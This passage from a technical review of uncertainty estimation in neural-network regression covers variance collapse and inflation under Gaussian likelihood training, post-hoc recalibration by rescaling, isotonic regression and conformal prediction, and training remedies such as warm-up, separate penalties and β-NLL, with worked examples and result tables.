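| O_II | Weak on the precision, enough on the mean to prevent overfitting | Leaves large residuals | Matches each training residual exactly |
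| S | Balanced | Follows the data without overfitting | Follows the noise |

The variance collapses in region O_I and grows too large in region U_II, and the two regions share a sharp boundary in parts of the diagram. A slight change in the penalties there can switch the model from a mean that fits every target, with variance near zero, to a flat mean, with all the structure in the data captured by the variance.

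A simplified calculation shows how such a jump can arise. Let the predicted mean be c · f(x), where f is the structure in the data, scaled to variance 1, and c is the share of it that the model uses. Let the remaining noise have variance 0.0001, and let the penalty on the mean be λc². With the best constant variance substituted, the objective is, up to a constant,

½ log[(1 − c)² + 0.0001] + λc².

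At λ = 4.5, the best value of c is 0.999 and the predicted standard deviation is 0.01. At λ = 4.6, the best c is 0.12 and the standard deviation is 0.88. The objective has one minimum near the full fit and another near the flat line, and which of them is lower changes between these two penalties. Under squared error, the best c would decline smoothly as λ increased. The logarithm causes the difference because removing the last bit of residual lowers it much more than removing the first, which makes a half-fitted mean a poor compromise.

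This kind of inflation occurs because the flat mean is the better solution under those penalties, not because the optimiser has stalled. Wong-Toi and colleagues trained only the mean for the first half of training, as Nix and Weigend advised, and the flat region still appeared. More training is unlikely to remove it.

### What the field theory assumes

To find out whether the diagram depends on a particular network, Wong-Toi and colleagues replaced the networks with a field theory, a tool from statistical physics that describes whole functions instead of weights. The mean and the precision become two smooth functions, and the penalty applies to their squared slopes. Setting the derivatives of the objective to zero gives two differential equations, both of which divide the penalty by the density of the data. The same penalty therefore forces simpler functions where data are sparse than where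 they are plentiful.

The substitution is exact only for linear models, where a penalty on squared slopes is equivalent to a penalty on squared weights. For other networks, it relies on an empirical finding that weight penalties tend to produce smoother functions. The theory also uses a single noisy sample of the targets instead of averaging over many. In their later paper, Wong-Toi and colleagues also assume, for convenience, that the observed targets form a curve with a well-behaved slope and that the precision has a positive lower limit, which caps the variance. Independent noise at neighbouring inputs does not form such a curve, so the first assumption idealises the noise that the variance is meant to capture.

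The 2023 analysis derives what happens at the edges of the square. With no penalties, no solution exists, and with no weight on the data, any pair of constant functions is optimal. The position, shape and sharpness of the boundaries inside the square come only from solving the equations numerically at 4,096 points and from training networks.

Wong-Toi and colleagues trained networks with three hidden layers of 128 units at 22 values of each parameter, six times per combination. They used simulated data sets of 64 points and four UCI data sets (Concrete, Housing, Power and Yacht). The same broad layout appeared on all the data sets, and on Concrete it also appeared in networks with one or two hidden layers. The results agree with the theory qualitatively, but the boundaries were sharper in the networks than in the numerical solutions, and O_II did not show up in every measure of the mean.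 Wong-Toi and colleagues say their numerical method is not accurate enough to predict good penalties for a real model.

### A one-dimensional search

The practical proposal is to search only along the diagonal ρ = 1 − γ. Near ρ = 0, the mean is penalized so heavily that it is flat. As ρ approaches 1, both penalties vanish and the model overfits. In ordinary penalty coefficients, going from ρ = 0.01 to ρ = 0.9 reduces the penalty on the mean from 98 to 0.011 and the penalty on the precision from 0.99 to 0.1. According to the phase diagram, the line should pass through S between these extremes. With 22 values per parameter, searching the diagonal requires testing 22 combinations instead of the 484 in a full grid.

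Wong-Toi and colleagues compared models chosen this way with β-NLL, the modified loss that Seitzer and colleagues propose, and with an ensemble of six networks trained by maximum likelihood. The table gives the mean squared error of the predicted mean on test data. ClimSim is a large collection of simulated climate data. The models trained on about ten million of its points to predict solar flux from 124 inputs.

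| Data set | Diagonal search | β-NLL | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concrete | 0.11 | 15.0 | 2.2 |
| Housing | 1.22 | 852 | 155 |
| Power | 0.035 | 0.031 | 0.018 |
| Yacht | 0.008 | 34 (340 in the main text) | 6.3 |
| ClimSim, solar flux | 0.29 | 0.49 | 1.01 |

The UCI targets are standardised to variance 1, so always predicting the average would give an error of about 1. By that measure, the diagonal search worked well on Concrete, Power and Yacht, but on Housing the chosen model was no better than a constant. The baseline errors in the tens and hundreds suggest that those runs diverged, so the comparison is stronger evidence of the danger of training for 500,000 passes through a few hundred points without suitable penalties than of the value of the diagonal itself. On Power, the largest of the four UCI data sets, both baselines predicted the mean more accurately than the diagonal search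 did.

In the ClimSim comparison, the two baseline figures for solar flux and their standard deviations are identical, to four decimals, to those the paper prints for a simulated data set called Curve. One of the two rows is probably a copying mistake. The figures for the predicted standard deviation do differ between the data sets. On ClimSim, the diagonal search's error for the predicted standard deviation is 0.12, against 0.29 for β-NLL.

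It is also unclear whether the chosen models lie in S. Wong-Toi and colleagues say in their appendix that they chose them by errors on the training data, where an interpolating model with vanishing variance gets the best possible score for both the mean and the standard deviation. On Power and Yacht, the test error of the predicted standard deviation is almost equal to that of the mean, as one would expect if the predicted standard deviations were close to zero. The average gap between stated and observed coverage was 0.22 on Power and 0.30 on Yacht, compared with 0.03 and 0.05 for the ensemble. They fairly object that this measure can favour badly underfitted models, but the poor values still count against calling the chosen models well calibrated. The phase diagram is better supported than the shortcut derived from it.

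### Does the optimisation failure occur in practice?

By 2025, many papers treated the optimisation failure as established. *Amplitude Uncertainties Everywhere All at Once* (2025), from particle physics, explains that a network may use high variance to account for poor mean estimates instead of improving them. *CAAL* and *Beyond Homoscedasticity* make related points, and all three papers argue from the gradient. The derivation in *Beyond Homoscedasticity*, for example, takes the derivatives at a single data point and varies σ² while holding the residual fixed. This proves that a large variance shrinks the update to the mean, but whether a whole network then stays badly fitted also depends on the rest of training.

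Jordahn and colleagues mostly did not find the failure in trained networks. They compared joint training by NLL with squared-error training on 13 prediction targets: ten molecular properties from the QM9 data set, age from face photographs, and two tabular data sets. They stopped each run based on the error of the mean on held-out data, not the NLL. Joint training made the mean absolute error 4% to 7% larger on four molecular energies. On the other nine targets, the error was lower or within 1%, and on California Housing it was about 5% lower. They did see uncertainty estimates collapse on the molecular and face data.

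Jordahn and colleagues suspect that other researchers stopped training too early because they monitored the NLL on validation data. As the variance collapses, the validation NLL gets worse even while the mean is still improving. Researchers who keep the network with the best validation NLL therefore get a mean that is not fully trained, with residuals and variances that are still large, and may blame the optimiser. The mechanism is plausible, since selection by validation NLL gave Tolloso and colleagues very early versions of their fine-tuned networks. But Jordahn and colleagues did not test their hypothesis by training the same networks under both stopping rules.

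Early stopping cannot explain the failure in the sine experiment, which ran for a fixed 10⁷ updates and which a second group reproduced. The failure is therefore real, at least for small networks on a nearly noise-free curve. It is less clear how often it happens elsewhere. The experiments of Jordahn and colleagues are better evidence on this than a sine wave because they cover three kinds of data and modern architectures, though they are less informative about small networks. Seitzer and colleagues' explanation requires regions that the network cannot fit early in training, and a large network, or one pretrained on millions of images like the one for face photographs, may have few of them. Low noise does not seem to be sufficient to cause the failure, because the networks learned the QM9 properties, which come from deterministic calculations and so contain no random noise.

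These results don't refute the phase diagram either. Jordahn and colleagues used weight decay, a form of regularisation, and their means did not become constant. This seems to conflict with the claim by Wong-Toi and colleagues that "just the tiniest amount" of regularisation on the mean produces a constant prediction. However, AdamW, the optimiser Jordahn and colleagues used, shrinks the weights in a separate step instead of adding a penalty to the loss, so the trade-off between penalty and likelihood differs.

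The results of Seitzer and colleagues on the UCI and robotics data are the hardest to explain. An error of 2.25 against 0.92 on Energy is far outside the range that Jordahn and colleagues observed. The optimiser, the stopping rule or the size of the network could account for the gap. Rerunning those benchmarks with a stopping rule based on the mean would show how much of it is due to the stopping rule.

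## What does collapse do to calibration, and can it be repaired after training?

A collapsed variance makes prediction intervals too narrow. With Gaussian errors, a 95% interval extends 1.96 predicted standard deviations (σ) to either side of the mean. If σ is too small by a factor of k, the interval extends only 1.96/k true standard deviations. The table gives the share of targets that such intervals contain.

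| σ too small by a factor of | 50% interval | 95% interval | 99% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 26.4% | 67.3% | 80.2% |
| 5 | 10.7% | 30.5% | 39.3% |
| 10 | 5.4% | 15.5% | 20.3% |

Choosing a higher nominal level hardly helps. If σ is ten times too small, even a 99% interval misses about four targets out of five. The NLL is more sensitive than coverage. If σ is too small by a factor of k, the expected NLL rises by k²/2 − log k − ½, which is 0.8 for k = 2, 10.4 for k = 5 and 47.2 for k = 10.

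In *Recalibration of Aleatoric and Epistemic Regression Uncertainty in Medical Imaging*, Laves, Ihler and colleagues (2021) tested a network that estimated a child's age from a scan of the hand. Its 90% intervals contained only about 50% of the true ages. To correct this, they had to multiply its standard deviations by 2.54. Under the Gaussian formula, standard deviations that are too small by that factor give 48% coverage, so the wrong scale accounts for nearly all of the shortfall.

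### Rescaling with one constant

If every σ is too small by about the same factor, a single multiplication repairs them all. Levi, Gispan and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating and Calibrating Uncertainty Prediction in Regression Tasks*, proposed multiplying all predicted standard deviations by a constant s, chosen to minimise the NLL on hold-out data. For the variances, the constant is γ = s². With the means and the original variances held fixed, the average loss on the hold-out data is

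½ log γ + average of ½ log σ² + (average of z²)/(2γ),

where z = r/σ is the standardised residual. The slope with respect to γ is 1/(2γ) − (average of z²)/(2γ²). Setting it to zero gives

γ = average of z².

Suppose that a network with collapsed variances makes these predictions on five hold-out points.

| Residual r | Predicted σ | z | z² | σ after rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0.10 | 12 | 144 | 1.01 |
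| −0.8 | 0.10 | −8 | 64 | 1.01 |
| 0.5 | 0.05 | 10 | 100 | 0.50 |
| −2.0 | 0.20 | −10 | 100 | 2.02 |
| 1.0 | 0.10 | 10 | 100 | 1.01 |

The squares add up to 508, so γ = 101.6 and each standard deviation grows by a factor of 10.1. Before rescaling, none of the five targets lies inside its 95% interval, and the average loss is 48.5. Rescaling brings all five inside their intervals and lowers the average loss to 0.51.

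Five points are too few in practice. If the errors are Gaussian, the relative standard error of γ is √(2/n), which is 63% for 5 points, 10% for 200 and 1.4% for 10,000. The relative error in the standard deviations is half as large, so 200 points are enough to set the scale to within about 5%. Outliers make the estimate less reliable because γ averages squares. If the last residual in the table were 10 instead of 1, γ would rise from 102 to 2,082.

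### Thirteen targets before and after rescaling

Jordahn and colleagues tested how much of the damage this constant can undo on the 13 targets introduced earlier, which include the tabular data sets California Housing and Year. They trained a mean and a variance jointly in four ways: with the plain NLL; with the NLL in natural parameters; with β-NLL, which reweights each data point by a power of its predicted variance; and with the "faithful" method, which trains the mean exactly as in squared-error training. They then fitted γ on hold-out data, which consisted of 10,000 QM9 molecules and 2,410 face photographs from UTKFace.

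The table shows the test NLL before and after rescaling for eight of the targets. The HOMO and LUMO energies are the energies of a molecule's highest occupied and lowest unoccupied electron orbitals. The zero-point energy is the vibrational energy a molecule keeps at absolute zero.

| Target | Plain NLL | Natural parameters | β-NLL | Faithful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HOMO energy | 281 → −1.94 | 264 → −1.91 | 62.0 → −1.92 | 164 → −1.72 |
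| LUMO energy | 212 → −2.28 | 346 → −2.26 | 81.4 → −2.27 | 417 → −1.85 |
| Internal energy at 0 K | 28.5 → −2.93 | 20.2 → −2.98 | 30.1 → −2.86 | 27.2 → −2.32 |
| Heat capacity | 31.5 → −2.02 | 10.4 → −1.98 | 18.5 → −2.03 | 21.3 → −1.91 |
| Zero-point energy | −4.49 → −4.81 | −4.56 → −4.92 | −4.38 → −4.95 | −4.12 → −4.12 |
| Age (UTKFace) | 27.4 → 3.37 | 54.9 → 3.41 | 12.1 → 3.32 | 104 → 3.60 |
| California Housing | 0.679 → 0.546 | 0.681 → 0.596 | 0.449 → 0.434 | 0.494 → 0.494 |
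| Year | 3.43 → 3.38 | 3.46 → 3.38 | 3.37 → 3.35 | 3.38 → 3.38 |

On nine of the ten molecular properties, all four methods had an NLL between 10 and 417 before rescaling and below −0.6 afterwards. None of the four training losses prevented the collapse on these data. The exact values before rescaling mean little because they varied greatly between training runs. For example, the NLL of 281 for the HOMO energy had a standard error of 173.

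The improvement in NLL gives an estimate of how far off the standard deviations were. If γ fits the test data as well as the hold-out data, rescaling lowers the NLL by ½(γ − 1 − log γ). The drop from 281 to −1.94 then implies a γ of about 570, so the standard deviations were too small by a factor of roughly 24. With Gaussian errors, a 95% interval from such a network would contain 6% or 7% of the targets. The same calculation gives a factor of about 8 for the internal energy and 7 for age. In the object-detection experiments of Levi and colleagues, the fitted factors were only 1.1 to 1.2.

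The exceptions are the zero-point energy and the two tabular data sets, where rescaling changed little. Jordahn and colleagues explain only the tabular results, which they attribute to training ending early. That explanation does not account for the zero-point energy, because its networks had the same architecture and training schedule as those for the other molecular properties.

### When the ranking survives

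Multiplying all variances by γ leaves their order unchanged, so rescaling cannot correct mistakes in how the collapsed network ranks its predictions by uncertainty. Jordahn and colleagues checked this ranking by discarding test predictions one at a time, starting with the largest predicted variance. If the ranking is right, the average error of the remaining predictions falls. The error fell for most molecular properties, even though the predicted variances were close to zero.

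They do not explain why the order survives. This may be because the variance follows the squared residual. If training shrinks the residuals everywhere by a similar factor, the variances shrink in proportion and keep their order. The five-point example is an ideal case, with every σ about ten times too small.

Judging by the NLL after rescaling, the learned variances sometimes retain little information. As a baseline, Jordahn and colleagues trained the mean alone with squared error and gave all predictions one constant variance. This baseline scored −1.69 on the HOMO energy, clearly worse than the −1.94 from plain NLL training after rescaling. But on enthalpy both scored −2.85, and on the internal energy at absolute zero the learned variances improved the score by only 0.08. The faithful method did worse than the constant variance on several targets, including the free energy, where it scored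 −1.48 and the constant scored −2.74. Its more certain predictions sometimes had larger errors than its less certain ones.

A predicted variance that is a poor guide to errors on familiar molecules can still help identify unfamiliar ones. For the internal energy and enthalpy targets, the study compared QM9 test molecules with molecules from another data set, Alchemy. The probability that a random Alchemy molecule received a larger variance than a random QM9 molecule was between 0.89 and 0.93 for every joint method except the faithful one. Rescaling the variances does not affect this use, which depends only on their order.

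### Fitting the variance after the mean

Jordahn and colleagues propose an alternative that avoids joint training. They train an ordinary network with squared error, freeze it, and fit the variance on the hold-out data, where training has not shrunk the residuals. Nix and Weigend's 1994 procedure had a similar second phase, but it used a small network and ended with joint training.

1. Run each hold-out input through the frozen network and record the features h_l at every layer l.
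2. For each layer, fit a linear head, σ_l² = softplus(w_l · h_l), by minimising the NLL with the mean held fixed.
3. Average the resulting Gaussians, which share the mean μ and differ only in their variances.

The result is a mixture with heavier tails than a single Gaussian, and its variance is the average of the σ_l². In the molecular networks, each head sums a contribution from every atom. Training one network took about 16 hours on a GPU, while fitting the heads took about an hour on a CPU once the features had been stored.

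Using all the layers is a precaution in case the last layer has dropped features that affect only the spread. *Principled Input-Output-Conditioned Post-Hoc Uncertainty Estimation for Regression Networks* (2025) also fits a variance output to a frozen network and, as a related precaution, gives that output the raw input as well as the prediction. In its example, a variance output that received only the prediction missed the input-dependent noise.

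In experiments by Jordahn and colleagues, linear heads on the last layer did badly, usually because the layer held information about the variance in a form they could not use. When a small neural network replaced the linear head, it matched the best linear head from an intermediate layer on ten of the 13 targets. A linear head can only raise the variance along one direction in feature space, so it cannot represent a variance that is low in the middle and rises on both sides. The small network failed to narrow the gap only on enthalpy and the face photographs, which is consistent with a loss of information in those cases.

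The small network was also much harder to tune. When predicting internal energy, a small network that took all the layers as input had an NLL of about 6 with weak weight decay and −1.72 at the best setting. The averaged linear heads had an NLL between −3.47 and −3.39 over a thousandfold range of weight decay.

When the densities of five heads are averaged, the mixture's density at any point is at least one fifth of the best head's, so its loss there exceeds that head's by at most log 5, or about 1.6. The loss of a single head has no such limit. For the gap between the HOMO and LUMO energies, the head on the last layer averaged an NLL of 38.2 over three runs, while the mixture scored −1.48.

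The table compares the heads with the constant variance and with the best of the four joint methods after rescaling.

| Target | Constant variance | Best joint method | Linear heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polarisability | −0.41 | −1.40 | −1.04 |
| HOMO energy | −1.69 | −1.94 | −1.96 |
| Internal energy at 0 K | −2.85 | −2.98 | −3.46 |
| Free energy | −2.74 | −2.90 | −3.16 |
| Age (UTKFace) | 3.43 | 3.32 | 3.25 |
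| California Housing | 0.663 | 0.434 | 0.519 |
| Year | 3.60 | 3.35 | 3.36 |

The heads scored best on ten of the 13 targets, though on five of those the advantage was 0.05 or less. The advantage was substantial on internal energy at absolute zero, internal energy at room temperature, enthalpy and free energy. These were the same four targets on which the jointly trained variances were almost uninformative about the errors.

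The mixture's heavier tails, which the rescaled networks did not have, could explain some of the advantage, but they cannot explain all of it. A single head on the third of the five layers outputs an ordinary Gaussian, and it still scored −3.37 on the internal energy at absolute zero.

The method needs surprisingly little hold-out data. With 200 points, about 0.2% of the size of the training set, the averaged heads already beat the jointly trained networks on internal energy. The single heads were much more sensitive to the amount of data. (The 200 points cover only the fitting of the variance. The researchers had also used hold-out data to decide when to stop training the mean.)

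### Large chemistry models

A method that doesn't change the network is most useful when retraining would take too much compute. Jordahn and colleagues applied the heads to UMA and AllScAIP, two models that predict molecular energies and whose training data include 100 million molecules. They fitted the heads on 10,000 other molecules, tested them on another 10,000, and repeated this on three separate samples.

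| | UMA, NLL | UMA, calibration error | AllScAIP, NLL | AllScAIP, calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant variance | 0.290 | 0.209 | −0.354 | 0.186 |
| One head on all layers together | 2.07 | 0.105 | −1.59 | 0.025 |
| Averaged heads | −1.36 | 0.133 | −1.94 | 0.053 |

The averaged heads improved the NLL by more than 1.5 on both models, and discarding the most uncertain predictions lowered the error almost as fast as discarding those with the largest actual errors. Two Bayesian methods that used only the last layer were hardly better than the constant variance on UMA, with NLLs of 0.26 and 0.27. The single head on all layers had the smaller calibration error on both models, although its NLL on UMA was poor and varied widely. The heads therefore improve on a constant variance, but it is unknown whether joint training would have done better, because nobody has trained these models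 that way.

### Where the heads lost

Jordahn and colleagues write that their method is at least on a par with joint training on everything except Year, but their results contradict this for polarisability and California Housing. On California Housing, which they list among the limitations, both the faithful method and β-NLL beat the heads.

The worse result on polarisability seems to come from the mean. The squared-error network had an average absolute error of 0.077, with a standard error of 0.026 over three runs, compared with 0.044 for plain NLL training. At least one of the squared-error runs probably went wrong, and fitting a variance afterwards can estimate the errors of such a mean but can't reduce them.

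The heads were also worse at recognising Alchemy molecules on the internal energy, enthalpy and free energy targets. For the internal energy at absolute zero, the Alchemy molecule received the larger variance with probability 0.71, compared with 0.91 for plain NLL training. On AllScAIP, the intermediate layers had no advantage, and heads on all the layers did about equally well.

### Isotonic regression

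Isotonic regression can correct small and large variances differently, whereas a single constant corrects only the average scale. It fits a step function that never decreases. *A systematic evaluation of uncertainty quantification techniques in deep learning* (2025) defines it as the function with the smallest squared error under that one constraint. To recalibrate variances, one fits it to the hold-out data with the predicted variance as input and the squared residual as target. If predicted variances of 0.01, 0.02 and 0.03 go with squared residuals of 1, 3 and 2, the corrected variances are 1, 2.5 and 2.5. The last two share a step because their squared residuals decrease as the predicted variance increases.

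Jordahn and colleagues found that isotonic regression was usually no better than rescaling by a single constant. For plain NLL training, isotonic regression gave an NLL of −1.93 on the HOMO energy, and rescaling gave −1.94. On predicting age from photographs, isotonic regression was worse than rescaling for all four joint methods. With natural parameters, its NLL was 9.23, compared with 3.41 for rescaling. They attribute such results to overfitting.

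Isotonic recalibration can still produce a collapsed variance if the hold-out point with the smallest predicted variance also has a tiny residual. That point then forms a step of its own, with the tiny squared residual as its corrected variance, and any new input that lands on this step gets the same variance. *Uncertainty quantification for expectation-calibrated predictions* (2026) makes the general point for predicted means that isotonic recalibration guarantees calibration only on the data used to fit it.

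Isotonic regression did help the faithful method on the targets where its ranking of variances was misleading. On enthalpy, it scored −2.85, the same as a constant variance, compared with −1.92 for rescaling. When larger predicted variances go with smaller errors, the best non-decreasing function is flat, so isotonic regression discards the ranking.

*Accurate Uncertainties for Deep Learning Using Calibrated Regression* (2018) introduced a second version, which corrects the whole predicted distribution instead of the variance. If 20% of the hold-out targets fall below the network's predicted 5% quantile, the method relabels it as the 20% quantile, and it does the same at every other level. With enough hold-out data from the same distribution as the test data, the predicted frequencies match the observed ones overall.

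### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction builds intervals directly from hold-out errors without assuming that the errors are Gaussian. The simplest form, split conformal prediction, sorts the n absolute hold-out residuals in ascending order. For 95% coverage, the margin around every new prediction is the residual at position 0.95(n + 1), rounded up. If the new case and the hold-out cases are exchangeable, meaning that any order of them is equally likely, the interval contains the target with at least 95% probability.

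The locally adaptive form sorts the absolute standardised residuals, |r|/σ, and multiplies the chosen value by each new σ. In the five-point example, the sorted values are 8, 10, 10, 10 and 12. For an 80% interval, the position is 0.8 × 6 = 4.8, rounded up to 5, so the interval is μ ± 12σ. Rescaling with γ would give μ ± 12.9σ. A 95% interval would need the sixth value, but there are only five, and at least 19 points are necessary. A collapse of the scale does no harm here, because if every σ were ten times smaller, the standardised residuals would be ten times larger and the intervals would stay the same.

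Jordahn and colleagues compared coverage and width over all 13 targets. The widths in the table are averages relative to split conformal prediction. The locally adaptive intervals use the networks trained with the plain NLL.

| Method | Coverage of 95% intervals | Width | Coverage of 80% intervals | Width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant variance | 90.6% | 1.36 | 85.8% | 1.82 |
| Plain NLL, rescaled | 95.8% | 1.38 | 89.3% | 1.83 |
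| β-NLL, rescaled | 95.7% | 1.12 | 88.5% | 1.49 |
| Averaged heads | 96.8% | 1.33 | 88.6% | 1.46 |
| One head on all layers | 93.2% | 0.87 | 81.7% | 1.16 |
| Split conformal | 94.9% | 1.00 | 80.2% | 1.00 |
| Locally adaptive conformal | 94.7% | 1.11 | 79.5% | 1.12 |

The second and last rows use the same networks and differ only in the correction. After rescaling, the 80% intervals are much too wide, while the 99% intervals are slightly too narrow, containing 98.0% of the targets. A few errors far larger than expected under a Gaussian could explain this. They would raise the average of z², making γ too large for ordinary cases but still too small for extreme ones. Laves and colleagues saw part of the same pattern in medical images, where rescaled 99% intervals were accurate but some intervals at lower levels were too wide. Conformal prediction avoids the problem by choosing a separate multiplier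 for each level.

Adapting the width to the input made the typical interval narrower than a constant one, but not the average interval. The median width of the adaptive 95% intervals was 0.85, and a minority of very wide intervals raised the average to 1.11. On the interval score, which penalises both width and missed targets, the single head on all layers ranked first on average, β-NLL second, the averaged heads third and locally adaptive conformal prediction fourth. Conformal prediction could also be combined with the heads to correct their coverage.

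Jordahn and colleagues measured only the NLL for isotonic regression, so their results do not show where it belongs in this table. *A Large-Scale Study of Probabilistic Calibration in Neural Network Regression* (Dheur and Ben Taieb, 2023) shows that the version of isotonic regression that corrects the whole distribution is a special case of conformal prediction and can therefore share its coverage guarantee. Across 57 tabular data sets, corrections after training gave the best calibration, while calibration penalties during training offered a good compromise between calibration and narrow distributions.

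### What one constant cannot fix

Rescaling doesn't correct a wrong ranking of the predicted standard deviations. Suppose that half the cases have a true standard deviation of 1 and half have 3, but the network predicts 0.3 for the first half and 0.1 for the second. The average of z² is 456, and rescaling by its square root changes the predictions to 6.4 and 2.1. The 95% intervals then contain nearly all the targets in the first half but only 84% in the second. The expected NLL is 1.81, worse than the 1.30 from predicting a constant variance.

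Overall coverage can be accurate even when the predicted standard deviations are useless for ranking cases by uncertainty. Levi and colleagues drew each standard deviation at random between 1 and 10, independently of the data, and then corrected the predicted distributions with the method from *Accurate Uncertainties*. The stated and observed frequencies agreed almost perfectly. The mismatch appeared only when they grouped the cases by predicted standard deviation and compared that prediction with the actual error in each group.

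Distribution shift is a separate problem, because γ is valid only for data like the hold-out set. If errors double under new conditions and the predicted variances stay the same, an interval that contained 95% of the true values will contain only 67%. When Laves and colleagues tested their hand-scan networks on images of breast tissue, the rescaled uncertainties rose only slightly. The uncertainty from an ensemble of five networks rose more. Conformal prediction does not solve this problem either, because cases from a different distribution are not exchangeable with the hold-out cases.

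When the mean is badly fitted, γ can be close to 1 even though the intervals are wrong at particular inputs. *Model-Free Local Recalibration of Neural Networks* (2024) fits a straight line with constant variance to data from the curve 10 + 5x², with x between 2 and 20 and a noise standard deviation of 30x. The fitted standard deviation, 384, is right on average, so γ is about 1. But at x = 20, the line is 270 too low and the noise has a standard deviation of 600, so a 95% interval contains only about 75% of the targets. At x = 2, where the noise has a standard deviation of only 60, the interval contains all of them. Recalibrating with the whole hold-out set did not fix this, but recalibrating each prediction with similar cases improved both the mean and the variance.

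Variance inflation has the same limit. In the sine-wave experiment, a flat prediction with a variance of 0.08 already has the right average scale, so γ would be close to 1 and the network would still miss the curve.

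## Which changes to training prevent the failures?

Rescaling does not change the mean, so variance inflation needs a remedy during training. Preventing collapse during training would also be useful, because rescaling requires hold-out data.

If a modified method still pushes the predicted variance toward zero at a training point that the network fits exactly, as the plain NLL does, it may slow the collapse but won't prevent it.

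### Fitting the mean first

In 1994, Nix and Weigend recommended a warm-up, in which the network learns the mean with the same fixed variance for every point before both outputs train together. The fixed variance gives all residuals equal weight, as squared error does, so the network cannot neglect the regions that it fits badly at first. With a warm-up, Sluijterman and colleagues got a network to learn the sine wave that joint training had missed, although the predicted variance seemed slightly overfitted.

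They also compared training methods on seven UCI data sets with a nested cross-validation. In each of ten rounds (five for the two largest data sets), they held out one part of the data for testing and used a second cross-validation on the rest to choose the strength of the weight penalty by likelihood. The mean and the variance had separate sub-networks, which could share one penalty strength or have one each. The table gives the root-mean-square error of the predicted mean on five of the data sets.

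| Data set | No warm-up, one penalty | No warm-up, two penalties | Warm-up, one penalty | Warm-up, two penalties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yacht | 8.87 | 3.31 | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| Energy | 2.20 | 0.47 | 0.85 | 0.51 |
| Concrete | 6.41 | 6.57 | 5.93 | 5.83 |
| Boston Housing | 3.56 | 3.56 | 3.84 | 3.84 |
| Kin8nm | 0.0717 | 0.0706 | 0.0771 | 0.0757 |

The warm-up reduced the error on Yacht by a factor of nine. On Boston Housing it made no clear difference, and on Kin8nm the error was about 7% higher with it. The networks with a warm-up also trained for twice as long, with 1,000 passes through the data in each of two phases. Sluijterman and colleagues report that 1,000 passes were enough for all networks to converge, so the extra training probably doesn't explain the improvement on Yacht.

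The Energy result is relevant to the poor mean predictions that Seitzer and colleagues reported on the UCI datasets. Their error with the plain NLL was 2.25, almost the same as the 2.20 that Sluijterman and colleagues found. Sluijterman and colleagues trained for a fixed number of passes, so stopping too early on the validation NLL cannot have caused their error. Adding either a warm-up or a second penalty removed most of it.

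After the warm-up, one can train both outputs or freeze the mean and train only the variance. According to classical theory, training both should give a better mean, because precise observations then get more weight. In the experiments, training both gave a clearly better mean on Concrete with one penalty (5.93 against 7.20), but had no advantage with two.

A warm-up does not prevent collapse. The second phase uses the ordinary NLL on the same training data, so the loss at exactly fitted points still keeps falling as the variance shrinks. If the mean already fits its targets closely when the warm-up ends, the variance starts to collapse as soon as the second phase begins training it.

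### Separate penalties

Weight penalties favour smoother functions, and the variance function is often smoother than the mean. In the linear models that Sluijterman and colleagues analyse, the best penalty is inversely proportional to the squared size of the true coefficients. The coefficients for the mean and the log-variance can differ in size, so a single penalty may not be best for both.

The data are also much less informative about the variance than about the mean. With Gaussian noise, the logarithm of a squared error equals the true log-variance plus a constant and a random term with a standard deviation of 2.2. A variance estimate based on a single error is therefore typically off by a factor of about nine. This fits the cross-validation results, where the best penalty on the variance was usually equal to the penalty on the mean or about ten times larger, and never smaller. Sluijterman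 and colleagues recommend making the variance penalty ten times larger when searching for the best value would take too much computation.

Penalizing the variance more strongly than the mean also made it possible to fit the sine wave without a warm-up, which did not work with equal penalties. If the variance cannot easily rise in one region, the network has to reduce its errors there by improving the mean.

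Such a penalty can limit collapse too, if it is strong enough. Suppose the network fits every target exactly and predicts the same log-variance a everywhere. With a penalty λa² added to the average NLL, the objective is

a/2 + λa²,

which is smallest at a = −1/(4λ). For λ = 0.1 the variance stops at 0.08, but for λ = 0.01 it falls to about 10⁻¹¹. If the penalty covers the weights of the output but not its bias, a constant variance costs nothing and there is no limit at all.

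### Reweighting the loss with β-NLL

Seitzer and colleagues multiply each point's NLL by σ^(2β), with β between 0 and 1. They apply a stop-gradient to this factor, so training treats it as a constant. The factor changes how strongly a point influences the update, but the network cannot lower the loss by shrinking it. The table gives the resulting gradients. Its last two columns are for the earlier example of a network whose errors are 0.02 on half of its targets and 0.28 on the other half, with predicted standard deviations equal to those errors.

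| β | Gradient for μ | Gradient for σ² | Size for μ where the error is 0.02 | Size for μ where the error is 0.28 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (μ − y)/σ² | (σ² − r²)/(2σ⁴) | 50 | 3.6 |
| 0.5 | (μ − y)/σ | (σ² − r²)/(2σ³) | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | μ − y | (σ² − r²)/(2σ²) | 0.02 | 0.28 |

With β = 0 the modified loss is the ordinary NLL, and with β = 1 the mean gets the same gradient as under squared error. At β = 0.5, all points whose predicted standard deviation matches their error have equal influence, so badly fitted regions are no longer underweighted. The value of the modified loss is a poor measure of model quality, so Seitzer and colleagues advise monitoring the ordinary NLL during training.

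With β = 0.5, networks of various sizes learned the sine wave without difficulty. The root-mean-square error fell by two thirds to 0.0064 on ObjectSlide and by 41% to 0.00096 on the robot-arm task. Both errors are slightly lower than those from training with squared error. The likelihood also improved on both tasks.

The gains were smaller on the twelve UCI data sets. The plain NLL gave the best mean, or one statistically tied for best, on five of them, compared with seven for β = 0.5 and nine for β = 1, still fewer than with squared error. With β = 0.5, the error on Energy halved to 1.12, but on Yacht it rose from 1.22 to 2.35, with a large spread between runs. Reweighting can also worsen the likelihood. In an experiment on estimating depth from photographs of rooms, β = 0.5 hardly changed the mean error but raised the NLL from 4.52 to 7.50.

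More recent results from Jordahn and colleagues support β-NLL for training the mean. It gave slightly more accurate means than the other methods on most of their targets. For the free energy of molecules, its mean absolute error was 7.11, compared with 7.55 for plain NLL and 7.21 for squared error.

β-NLL fails the check for collapse, because the gradient for σ² is zero only when σ² = r², whatever the value of β. It does slow the decline. With an exponential output and a residual of zero, the variance under the plain NLL takes 9.2 units of training time to fall from 1 to 0.01. The same calculation gives 36 units for β = 0.5 and 198 for β = 1. This may be why β-NLL had the least extreme NLL before rescaling on several of the molecular properties and on the face photographs, even though it still collapsed there.

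### Faithful regression

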